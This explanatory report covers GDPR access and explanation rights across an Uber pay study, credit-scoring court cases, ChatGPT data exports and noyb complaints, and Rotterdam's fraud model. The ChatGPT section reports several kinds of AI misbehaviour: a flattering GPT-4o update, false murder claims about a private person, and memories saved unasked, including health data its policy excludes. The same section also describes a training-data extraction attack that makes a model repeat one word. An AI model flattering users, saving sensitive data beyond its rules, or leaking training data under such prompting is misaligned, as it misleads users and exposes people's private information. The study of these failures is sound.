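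### What the study can establish

The 258 drivers were volunteers and made up about 0.26% of Uber's 100,000 UK drivers. People who sign up with a campaigning organisation may be more likely to have had trouble with Uber. The sample was also young, with 58% of drivers under 40, compared with 32% of all private hire drivers in London. However, the share among Uber's own drivers was 52% in a 2019 study with an Uber co-author. Even a closer match on age and sex wouldn't show that the volunteers' pay was typical.

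The researchers state that a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period, and drivers may have changed how they worked. However, the researchers can attribute the trip-to-trip variation in Uber's share directly to the new system, because the share could not vary under a fixed commission.

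The files also show the algorithm's results but not the rules that produced them. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on targeting trips at drivers based on their preferences and behaviour. The researchers can't tell whether Uber offers two drivers different pay for the same job. To find out, they would need to see what Uber offered several drivers for the same trip at the same moment, and the reasons for any difference.

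Even so, access requests gave the researchers years of records from Uber's own systems, which they could not have obtained by scraping an app or collecting screenshots. They have published their code and data so others can check the work. This matters because Worker Info Exchange campaigns against Uber and uses the results as evidence. The method also requires substantial resources. Getting platforms to answer often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers, and someone then had to store a large amount of personal data safely.

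Platform workers in Austria, Belgium, France, Poland and Spain also requested their data and donated it to researchers as part of the GDPoweR project, according to a comparative report from the European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research. People can donate their chatbot histories in much the same way.

### When a request counts as abuse

The drivers in the Oxford study asked for their data partly to support research and campaigning. Whether the GDPR protects such requests depends on how much the requester's motive matters. The Amsterdam District Court did not require drivers to give a reason, but in March 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered motive in *Brillen Rottler* (Case C-526/24), the dispute over the optician's newsletter.

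Lawyers call the scheme alleged in the case "GDPR hopping". According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court Defines Limits to the GDPR Right of Access*, the Court held that a request can be excessive because of its nature, not only because of the number of requests. But datenschutz notizen's *When access requests become abusive* calls the threshold for abuse strict and difficult to meet in practice. The controller has to prove the abusive intention. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU First Request for Access May Be Rejected as Abusive Under GDPR* explains that a wrongful refusal can itself make the company liable for damages, even if it did nothing else wrong with the data. The person cannot claim damages if they handed over their data in order to create the claim.

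Uber drivers are in a very different position because they must hand over data to work, and those who join a study want Uber to answer their requests. Even a driver who hopes to claim unpaid wages is seeking compensation for something that happened before the request. A company could still argue that research and bargaining have nothing to do with data protection. The ruling offers little support for that argument, but a proposed change to the GDPR would strengthen it.

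### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The package would let a controller refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person exploits their GDPR rights "for purposes other than data protection", as quoted by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The Commission's explanatory text also says that controllers should face a lower burden of proof when they call a request excessive, and that very broad requests should count as excessive.

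Both points would have mattered to the Oxford study. The drivers stated in their affidavits that they were requesting the data for advocacy and research, which Uber could have cited as grounds for refusal. They also asked for all their data because they couldn't know in advance which of 40 files would contain the passenger's fare.

The Commission presents the package as simplification and expects it to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Companies receive some requests made in bad faith, and answering them takes staff time. But the argument for a broader rule is weaker now because *Brillen Rottler*, which the Court decided four months after the proposal, already lets companies refuse the clearest cases.

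Most of the published objections concern workers. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung wants legislators to reject the change because workers use access requests to gather evidence for labour claims as well as data protection claims. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* warns that employers could turn down collective requests, including those that trade unions support. In a position paper, European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objects that controllers could also delay their answers, or refuse because they presume the person already has the information (EDRi, 2026).

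The European Trade Union Institute tested the proposal on four past workplace cases, including the Uber and Ola litigation. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports the institute's conclusion that workers might have to write more specific requests, contest more refusals and pay for legal help to get information their employer already holds. The institute also argues that the proposed change to automated decisions would have strengthened Uber's position on fraud dismissals, because a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The test is a legal argument about what courts would probably do, and the institute has a side in the dispute because it is linked to trade unions. Still, the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment.

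The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has been working on a narrower version. Its June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), appears to drop the reference to purposes other than data protection, the lower burden of proof and the passage on broad requests. A controller would instead have to demonstrate an abusive intention. This is much closer to *Brillen Rottler* and would probably not affect most research requests.

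However, the draft's examples of abuse include requests made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure", which could cause trouble for litigants. A company facing a lawsuit might say that about any request from its opponent, although gathering evidence is different from disrupting a case.

The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their final position on 21 October, and the June wording may have changed by then. In Parliament, a joint draft report from the civil liberties and industry committees largely keeps the existing safeguards on individuals' rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations between the institutions can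 begin only once Parliament has agreed its own position. Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November 2026, so the end-of-year deal that national leaders had asked for now looks ambitious. The current GDPR rules apply until a new law takes effect.

### Requests written with AI

The Omnibus would not amend UK law, but the UK regulator, the ICO, has addressed access requests written with chatbots. People increasingly write requests this way, and some are long, repetitive and full of irrelevant law. The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), published on 11 November, tells organisations that they must treat these requests like any others. A request that cites a non-existent court case is still valid if it's clear that the person wants their own data.

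Organisations can still use their usual options for unclear, complex or excessive requests, and may also suggest that the person check the draft before sending it. Checking helps the requester too, because a chatbot can invent a contact address and the reply contains personal data.

Two parts of the guidance matter for anyone planning a study like the Oxford one. The first covers requests made through a representative. The ICO warns that fraudsters can use AI to forge identity documents and letters of authority, and advises organisations that suspect a forgery to contact the person being represented directly. A group that sends hundreds of requests should therefore expect checks on its authority and warn its volunteers that the company may contact them.

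The second is metadata, the technical details attached to a record, such as its creation time. The guidance gives metadata as an example of the information of limited value that AI-written requests often ask for, and notes that organisations need only make a reasonable and proportionate search. But seemingly trivial details can be essential to an audit. Without timestamps, the Oxford researchers could not have matched payments to trips or calculated Uber's share. A requester who needs such details would do well to name the fields and explain what they are for.

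## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what a company must explain about a credit score

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the court papers as CK, because an automated check had rated her credit too low. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, had carried out the check. CK tried for years to find out how the agency had reached that result, and her case eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

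### What CK asked for and what she got

CK first asked the agency about her score. According to the SAFE Finance Blog, the score the agency gave her indicated excellent creditworthiness, which made the refusal harder to understand. The agency also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect and had told her enough.

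In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had breached Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. CK could not tell from the agency's answer how it had calculated her score, and the agency had at the very least failed to justify withholding more. The judgment became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so because it considered that the agency had already met its obligation. The agency had sent CK nothing new since losing the case, and she sued again.

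The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to decide exactly what the agency must hand over, and it appointed an expert to advise. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records the expert's minimum list:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

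NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* calls the formula a "global" explanation because it describes how the model treats everyone. The values assigned to CK describe only her case.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check whether the agency was telling the truth. Richard de la Tour (2024), an Advocate General who advises the CJEU, explains in his opinion *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the agency would have to give her details, without anonymising them, of at least 25 comparable people it had scored under the same rule at about the same time. She could then apply the formula to their data and see whether it produced the scores they had been given. The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check, because the agency had shown CK a very good rating, while the refusal was based on a profile that rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. But the check would also have shown her the finances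 of at least 25 strangers. The court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

### When a score is itself a decision

The CJEU paused CK's case while it handled a more basic dispute about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. In July 2018 a woman known as OQ applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment. The bank refused the loan. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

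If that were right, nobody would have to explain the score. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first interpretation of Article 22 according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and the score affected OQ significantly, since the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer, continue or end a contract.

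People seeking an explanation now have to show that a company drew strongly on their score, and German courts have disagreed about how they can show this. The Bamberg Regional Court inferred strong reliance from the commercial use of SCHUFA scores and from letters sent by banks, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in four cases brought by people who wanted more information from SCHUFA. It confirmed that what matters is whether the company using the score relies on it, according to Nicolas (2026), *SCHUFA-Urteil*. The court set aside all four judgments and made it easier for consumers to prove their case, but SCHUFA does not have to tell them anything more for now, according to Hesse (2026), *SCHUFA vor Gericht*. A court in Dresden must rehear the cases, according to ntv's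 *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) calls the October rulings a dangerous turn that attracted little notice because SCHUFA is already replacing its old score. In practice, someone who wants to correct a bad score before applying for a loan may have no refusal to cite.

### What the Court required in CK's case

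On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the automated process works and of the result in their own case. It reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for them.

The company must therefore explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. In CK's case, the agency had to explain why the profile behind the refusal differed from the good rating it had shown her. If it had never given her that profile, she was entitled to see it.

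Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand either. The company need not disclose its full algorithm, but the algorithm's complexity does not excuse it from giving an explanation. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

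Richard de la Tour had proposed a stricter standard. He wanted companies to disclose their criteria and the weight of each one, and to give the person enough information to verify that the method led to the result. The Court's answer includes neither requirement. It requires a true explanation but gives the person no clear way to check whether it is true.

A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the requester may see. An Austrian law generally barred access that would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. As the Vienna court had pointed out, the new arrangement has a disadvantage for the requester, because a judge may see the formula while the person it affected does not. But a judge with an expert's help can test the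 formula on other people's files, which few requesters could do themselves.

### How national courts have applied it

OQ won in Wiesbaden in late 2025, more than seven years after the bank refused her loan. The court held that abstract or general information was not enough and that SCHUFA had to explain how it had produced her particular score, according to a court press release reprinted by IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on her score, explain how changes to individual items would alter it, and tell her whether data about her neighbourhood played a part. SCHUFA may keep its formula and comparison groups secret. The court left the regional data protection commissioner to choose how to enforce the ruling, and allowed an appeal.

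Other courts have disagreed on whether an agency must disclose weights and whether it can refuse by citing trade secrets. In LG Bayreuth (2025), a Bavarian regional court required an agency to explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight, and held that trade secrets did not excuse it from doing so. Another German court rejected a similar claim and accepted the trade-secret defence. In Austria, a court applying the CK ruling rejected another agency's claim to secrecy, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*.

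In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held that the general economic statistics a credit agency uses in its scores are not personal data, so a person can't obtain them under the ordinary right to a copy. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* notes that the court did not decide whether the agency must disclose them as part of its explanation under Article 15(1)(h), so a requester would do well to cite both rights.

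### An invented score

A small example shows how much depends on the type of explanation. Suppose a phone company accepts applicants who score at least 50 points under this rule:

score = 50 + 4 × years at address − 20 × missed payments − 10 × flagged area

The last term is 1 if the applicant lives in an area with many unpaid bills, and 0 otherwise. Ana has lived in such an area for three years. She has never missed a payment, but her file shows one missed payment. Her score is 50 + 12 − 20 − 10 = 32, and the company refuses her.

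If Ana receives only the formula, she learns that a missed payment lowers a score by 20 points, but not that the company has recorded one for her. She also needs her own data, which the ordinary right of access covers. With both, she can find the error and check that her score adds up to 32. She could hardly do that with SCHUFA's older system, which drew on more than 250 possible factors.

A list of the points that each factor added or removed in Ana's case would also reveal the error, but a list of average weights would not. "Payment history counts for 40% of the score" is true of every customer, so it would not help her check her own file. The European guidelines that Richard de la Tour quotes refer to weights "on an aggregate level", so a company could follow that phrase closely without helping her find the error.

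Explanations of what would have changed the result give the company more choice about what to say. It could truthfully tell Ana that she would have scored 52 with no missed payments, or after eight years at her address. The second answer would leave her waiting five years because of somebody else's unpaid bill. Wiesbaden's requirement to explain the effect of changing individual items gives the company less choice than the CJEU's looser suggestion.

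| What Ana receives | Reveals the false missed payment? | Reveals the area penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| The formula alone | No | Yes |
| The formula and her data | Yes | Yes |
| Points for each factor in her case | Yes | Yes |
| "You would have passed with no missed payments" | Yes | No |
| "You would have passed after eight years at your address" | No | No |

Neither of the last two explanations mentions the area penalty, because removing that penalty alone would have raised Ana's score only to 42. Her neighbour, who has lived there for two years and has a clean record, scores 48. He would have scored 58 without the penalty, so the same type of explanation would show him that his address was the reason he didn't get the contract.

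Discrimination is harder to expose. If the formula included sex, which was on the expert's list of CK's data, any complete list of factors would show it. But suppose 60% of one ethnic group live in flagged areas, compared with 10% of everyone else. The area penalty then lowers scores by an average of 6 points in that group and 1 point among other people. Ana could not learn this from the table. An investigator would need data on many applicants, including their ethnicity, and would also have to check whether living in a flagged area predicts unpaid bills after accounting for the other factors.

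Even the list of points is unambiguous only because this rule adds up its factors. Suppose the company takes off another 10 points when an applicant has both a missed payment and a flagged address, so that Ana scores 22. Deleting the missed payment would now gain her 30 points and removing the flag would gain her 20, but doing both would gain her 40, not 50, because the extra penalty depends on both factors and can be removed only once. A common method, Shapley values, averages each factor's effect over the possible orders of removal and attributes 25 points to the missed payment and 15 to the flagged address. Another method might divide them differently. More complicated models have many such interactions, so two companies could give different lists for the same score without either of them lying.

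Ana also has to trust that the company used this rule. It could give her a simple formula that happens to produce her score but not other people's, which is why CK's expert asked for 25 comparison cases.

SCHUFA's new score reduces this problem. It uses 12 published factors, including the person's age and how long SCHUFA has had a record of them, according to the consultancy PwC. SCHUFA has promised to publish the points for each factor, so that people can calculate their own scores and see how any change would affect them.

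### Language models and chatbots

Suppose the phone company replaces its formula with a large language model that takes Ana's file as input and outputs "accept" or "refuse". The company would still have to explain the decision to her, because the model's complexity would not exempt it, but doing so would be much harder. The model has billions of weights, and no single weight represents how long she has lived at her address. The company could prompt the model to explain its answer, but the model could produce a plausible paragraph about payment history even if payment history did not cause the refusal.

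The company could still find out what would have changed the result. Since the model's answers can vary, the company could run the file 100 times as it stands and 100 times without the false record of a missed payment. If the model refused Ana 80 times in the first set and 30 times in the second, she would have good evidence that the false record harmed her. The company could run this test only if it had kept the version of the model and the instructions it was using at the time. A company that can't produce this kind of explanation might be safer using a simple rule for the decision.

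Most of a chatbot's replies, such as a recipe suggestion or a corrected essay, have no legal or similarly serious effect on the user, so the developer probably doesn't have to explain them under Article 15(1)(h). CK's case gives little support to a requester who argues for a wider duty, because it concerned an automated decision.

The answer may change if someone acts on the chatbot's reply. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to rate prospective tenants and nearly always follows its ratings. By the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the rating could be an automated decision, but it's less clear who would have to explain it. SCHUFA knows what lenders use its scores for, whereas a chatbot's developer may not know that a landlord is rating tenants with it. The landlord looks more like the controller, having chosen to use the tenants' data this way. But the landlord knows no more about how the model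 works than a bank knows about SCHUFA's formula, so the tenant could face the same gap in protection that the Court set out to close.

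## ChatGPT: what access requests to a chatbot's developer return

A chatbot's developer must give people in Europe a copy of their personal data when they ask, though it may not have to explain an ordinary reply. For ChatGPT, that copy includes the user's conversations, so anyone with a personal account can get their own output logs from OpenAI. OpenAI discloses much less about what its models learned about people during training. The privacy campaign group noyb has filed two complaints about false statements ChatGPT made about people, and one also covers an incomplete answer to an access request.

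### What a user can download

Users can request an export in ChatGPT's settings or through OpenAI's privacy portal. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* gives a maximum wait of seven days, within the GDPR's one-month limit. The user receives a ZIP archive containing their conversations in JSON, which software can easily read, along with other account data and a browser-based viewer.

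*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a study of archives collected from volunteers, gives a fuller list of their contents. The conversation file held prompts and replies, labelled with the time and the model used. It also held stored memories, the facts that ChatGPT saves about a user for later conversations, which appear as messages to an internal tool. Other files held conversations the user had shared, ratings they had given to replies, and documents and images. The researchers chose not to collect another file, which held the user's name, email address and phone number.

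OpenAI holds more than this. Its *Europe privacy policy* lists IP addresses, device details, approximate location and information from security partners. It also mentions monitoring content for misuse and estimating users' ages. A record that a safety filter had flagged someone's chat would be personal data, as would an estimate of their age, so Article 15 should cover both unless an exception applies. But neither OpenAI's export page nor the researchers' list mentions safety flags or age estimates, so it makes sense to ask for them by name through the portal or by email. OpenAI might object that details of a flag would help people evade its filters, much as Uber argued about fraud detection.

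An export can't restore deleted chats. OpenAI normally erases these within 30 days but may keep some longer for safety or legal reasons, so a specific request for them could still succeed. People who use ChatGPT through an employer's Business or Enterprise account have no export button, and OpenAI directs them to whoever runs the account.

Google's chatbot, Gemini, writes three drafts for each prompt and by default shows only one. According to Google's *Export Gemini data*, the download includes all three. A user who finds a false claim in a reply can check whether the other drafts repeat it, which gives some idea of whether the mistake was a one-off.

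### The wrong date of birth

noyb filed its first complaint in April 2024, with the Austrian data protection authority, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT had got wrong. Fortune (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and OpenAI told him that this was impossible. The complaint said that OpenAI would only try to filter or block requests tied to his name, according to CPO Magazine's *Austrian GDPR Complaint Claims OpenAI Refuses to Correct Potentially Libelous ChatGPT Hallucinations*. Blocking his name would also have hidden accurate information about him.

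The complaint also said OpenAI had failed to disclose what data led to the false date or where the data came from. Under Article 15, a controller that got someone's data from elsewhere must provide "any available information" about the source. OpenAI could argue that it has none, because a language model doesn't record which documents led to which answer. But noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* argues that a company can keep records of its training data and so have at least some idea of its sources.

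noyb has a good point, although such records wouldn't fully explain the answer. By searching the training data for Schrems's name, OpenAI could find out whether any page gave the false date. If none did, the model probably guessed. If several did, OpenAI could name them without being able to prove which one had influenced the model.

After the Austrian authority tried to settle the dispute, OpenAI sent Schrems a further answer in June 2024. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, notes that this answer "still seems to be not complete". The authority then decided it did not have sole jurisdiction, and the complaint went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. The Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb still listed the case as pending in December 2025.

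### The false murder story

The second complaint, which noyb (2025) filed with Norway's data protection authority, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder the third, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But according to the complaint, ChatGPT correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number of his sons, and the age gap between the two boys was close to the real one.

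The log of this conversation is strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but it doesn't show where the accurate details came from. OpenAI's training data may have mentioned Holmen's family, or he may have told ChatGPT about his sons in an earlier chat. ChatGPT may also have got them right by chance, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. An access request could have helped narrow this down, because his export would have contained any surviving chat about his sons, and OpenAI could have searched its training data for his full name.

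The complaint, however, relies only on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, and does not allege a breach of the right of access. noyb asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggests a fine. When Holmen complained to OpenAI himself, he received what noyb calls a "template-answer".

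According to an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after an update, and noyb links the change to the chatbot's new ability to search the web. noyb and Holmen still worry that the model has retained false information about him. It could have, because a chatbot that fetches pages about a person can answer correctly even if its weights still encode false information. To find out, someone would need to question the same model repeatedly with web search switched off.

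noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office had no substantial say over the model. The case went to Ireland anyway, and the DPC now leads it. In late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending, with no new entry in its log since June 2025.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI accepts that its training data contains some information about people, since a lot of online content is about people. The company says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information it uses, including a tool it built to detect and mask personal details before training. But it maintains that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data, because training only adjusts their weights.

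Regulators disagree about whether a language model itself contains personal data. In a 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model contains fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them, which don't identify anyone. On this view, people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious in an opinion that December, which the Irish regulator had requested. It told regulators to decide case by case, and to treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting that data, directly or through prompts, is insignificant.

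Experiments have made the Hamburg view harder to defend. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to produce other text, some of it copied from its training data, including real people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. A model that can reproduce someone's phone number without looking it up must encode that number somehow, even though OpenAI is right that a model is not a database with an entry for each person. Models are much more likely to memorise text that appears many times, so ChatGPT has not necessarily memorised something about everyone in its training data.

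The answer affects what a developer must disclose:

- If the model contains no personal data, an access request still covers the training data, for as long as the developer keeps it, and the requester's own chats.
- If it does, the developer would in principle also have to tell people what the model contains about them.

Nobody can read what the model has learned about a person off its weights, and a copy of the weights would be useless to most requesters. The developer could instead ask the model about the person many times, with web search off, and report the answers. If it asks for Schrems's date of birth 100 times and gets the same date 95 times, the model has probably learned that date. If it gets 60 different dates, the model is mostly guessing. Even a consistent answer can be false, so the developer would need to warn the requester that some answers might be made up.

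OpenAI handles requests about training data individually. It asks people for details such as their name, relevant web addresses or examples of the model's output. The GDPR allows this, but people who want to know which pages OpenAI used may not be able to name them.

People who have never used a chatbot may also have data in these systems. An AI agent with access to someone's email can read messages from everyone who writes to that person, and most of them won't know. Several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained this way but have committed not to, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December. The regulator has not named the companies. A correspondent could send access requests to these companies, but would have no account through which to find the data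 or prove their identity.

### Access to the regulator's file

A person who complains to a regulator may want to see what the company told the regulator. In July 2024 the Austrian authority ordered that a letter from OpenAI be kept out of the file that noyb could inspect. In August the authority confirmed that a supposedly confidential document, apparently the same letter, was not confidential, and by then it had already sent noyb the full text.

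The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled on whether complainants can use an access request to obtain data from the regulator itself. Joachim Lindenberg, a German journalist and data protection blogger, had complained to Bavaria's regulator about a company and then asked for the data in his complaint file. The regulator refused, citing a state law that excludes any right of access to its files. *Bavaria's data watchdog faces November 5 EU ruling on access requests* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator later let him see the file but denied that it had to.

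Lindenberg won on 5 November 2026, when the Court held in Case C-205/25 that a regulator handling a complaint is a controller of the complainant's data and generally owes them access to it. A law that excludes all such access breaches the GDPR. The regulator can redact other people's data to protect them, but it can't withhold everything on the grounds of their privacy. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft auch von der Aufsicht* ("Access from the regulator too"), stresses that the judgment creates no general right to see the whole file.

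The judgment does not expressly settle how much of a company's statement to the regulator a complainant can obtain. Pfitzer expects passages about the complainant to count as their personal data. If OpenAI had told the Irish regulator how often Holmen's name appeared in its training data, he would have a good claim to that passage, but a weak one to a general description of how OpenAI trains its models.

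This excludes some of the most useful material a regulator may hold. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary programme in which companies discuss AI products with the regulator before launch. Records of those discussions could contain a lot of information about a system without mentioning any particular user.

### Studies of donated histories

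Researchers can study ChatGPT's replies without waiting for a regulator, because users can export their chat histories and donate them. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and offered $5 for each set of conversations. They received 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, containing about 825,000 turns, each made up of one prompt and its reply.

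The paper describes the donors as exercising their GDPR right of access, though half lived in the United States, where people generally can't rely on the GDPR. OpenAI offers the export button to personal accounts whether or not the GDPR applies. This makes the research much easier than the study of Uber drivers' pay, but much of it depends on a feature that OpenAI could change.

Karnam and colleagues found that ChatGPT suggested where the conversation might go next in about 43% of turns, and that users followed a little over two-fifths of those suggestions. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%, especially after OpenAI released GPT-4o. ChatGPT presented itself as humanlike in 47.1% of its messages, and this behaviour doubled over the period.

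Longer conversations give users more chances to follow a suggestion, so the rise from 11% to 50% does not mean that each suggestion became four times as persuasive. If a user has a 5% chance of following a suggestion in each turn, they will follow at least one in about 10% of two-turn conversations and 26% of six-turn conversations. The researchers also used GPT-4o to label conversations that it had partly written.

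Researchers can also use the donated files to check a company's stated policy. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined stored memories in the histories of 80 of these donors. They searched for the internal messages that confirm a memory update, then traced each one back to what the user had just written. They found 2,050 memories from 65 people.

Only 84 of the memories, or 4%, followed a detected request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT appears to have saved the rest without being asked. The researchers looked for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory", so they may have missed requests with unusual wording or in other languages, and about 60% of the donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But missed requests probably don't explain most of the other 96%.

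Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks it to. Yet 7% of the memories contained data in the GDPR's most protected categories, and 35% of participants had health information saved. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling, and its labels matched the researchers' 74% of the time on average.

Most memories were faithful to what the user had written. In the researchers' main test, 77% repeated or paraphrased the user's words and another 14% followed logically from them. GPT-4o judged 4% to be unsupported, although some of those may have come from uploaded files it had no access to. Other memories slightly overstated what the user had said. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Dash and colleagues needed the conversations to check this,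 because a list of memories doesn't show what prompted them.

Larger collections now exist. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy, drew on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Its researchers replaced names and places with general labels and analysed the conversations of the 1,057 people who had written enough messages. Donors risk their privacy in such studies. In the consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), another study of exported histories, the researchers warned donors that they could not have their data deleted later, because there would be no record of whose it was.

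### What the files leave out

Donated histories show how a chatbot behaves with people using it for their own purposes, which a laboratory test can only imitate. They are less useful for explaining a particular reply, because the user's prompt is only part of what the model receives. The developer adds system instructions that tell the model how to behave, and many recent models also write out hidden reasoning before they answer. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers mention system instructions or hidden reasoning in their descriptions of the exported files.

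An access request might not obtain the system instructions, because instructions that are identical for millions of users are hardly personal data about one of them. An Austrian court held similarly that general statistics in a credit score were not personal data. A user has a better claim to the model's hidden reasoning about their own prompt, if the developer has kept it.

The files name the model behind each reply, but not necessarily the exact version. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times under the same name, and in April 2025 it withdrew one update because the model had become too flattering. A researcher could compare the date of a chat with OpenAI's announcements, but a gradual rollout would leave some doubt about which version the user had.

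An even greater limitation is that each person can obtain only their own conversations. If one user in 1,000 had a conversation in which ChatGPT encouraged something dangerous, a random sample of 300 users would have a 74% chance of including no such person, and a sample of 1,252 would have a 29% chance. Real donors are not a random sample, and they can delete embarrassing or distressing chats before they export the rest. The most serious cases may be missing because the GDPR does not cover the dead, so bereaved families need another way to obtain a relative's chats. Litigants can sometimes get a much larger sample of other users' conversations through a court order, as the New York Times did in its case against OpenAI.

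## Rotterdam: a welfare-fraud model released under freedom of information law

An access request yields only the requester's own data, but a freedom of information request can yield a whole system if a public body holds it. In this way, Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Its journalists tested the model on thousands of people's records and published the results with the magazine WIRED in March 2023.

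Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. The consultancy Accenture built the original model, which the city started using in 2017. The city took over development in 2018 and suspended the model in 2021.

### How the journalists obtained the model

In 2021 the journalists began asking governments across Europe for the code, models, training data and documents behind systems like this one. Rotterdam was the most open from the start. It answered their first request with the source code that trained the model, a list of the input variables and their relative importance, evaluations of the model's performance, and its handbook for data scientists. The code showed how to build the model, but the response did not include the trained model file, which was needed to calculate risk scores.

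The city refused to hand over the file. The Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), the journalists' account, explains that the city relied on an exemption for documents whose release would hinder a public body's efforts to control offences. It argued that fraudsters would use the file to game the system. The dispute lasted about a year, and the two sides also negotiated informally. At one point the city agreed to create synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, so that the journalists could train a similar model. At another it agreed to let them run tests on the real data, on an offline computer in its basement, but it backed out both times. The journalists kept sending new requests, which produced a few more documents.

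In September 2022, an independent committee heard the journalists' appeal. The case was so unfamiliar that the chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later, the city invited the journalists to a meeting and agreed to release the model file.

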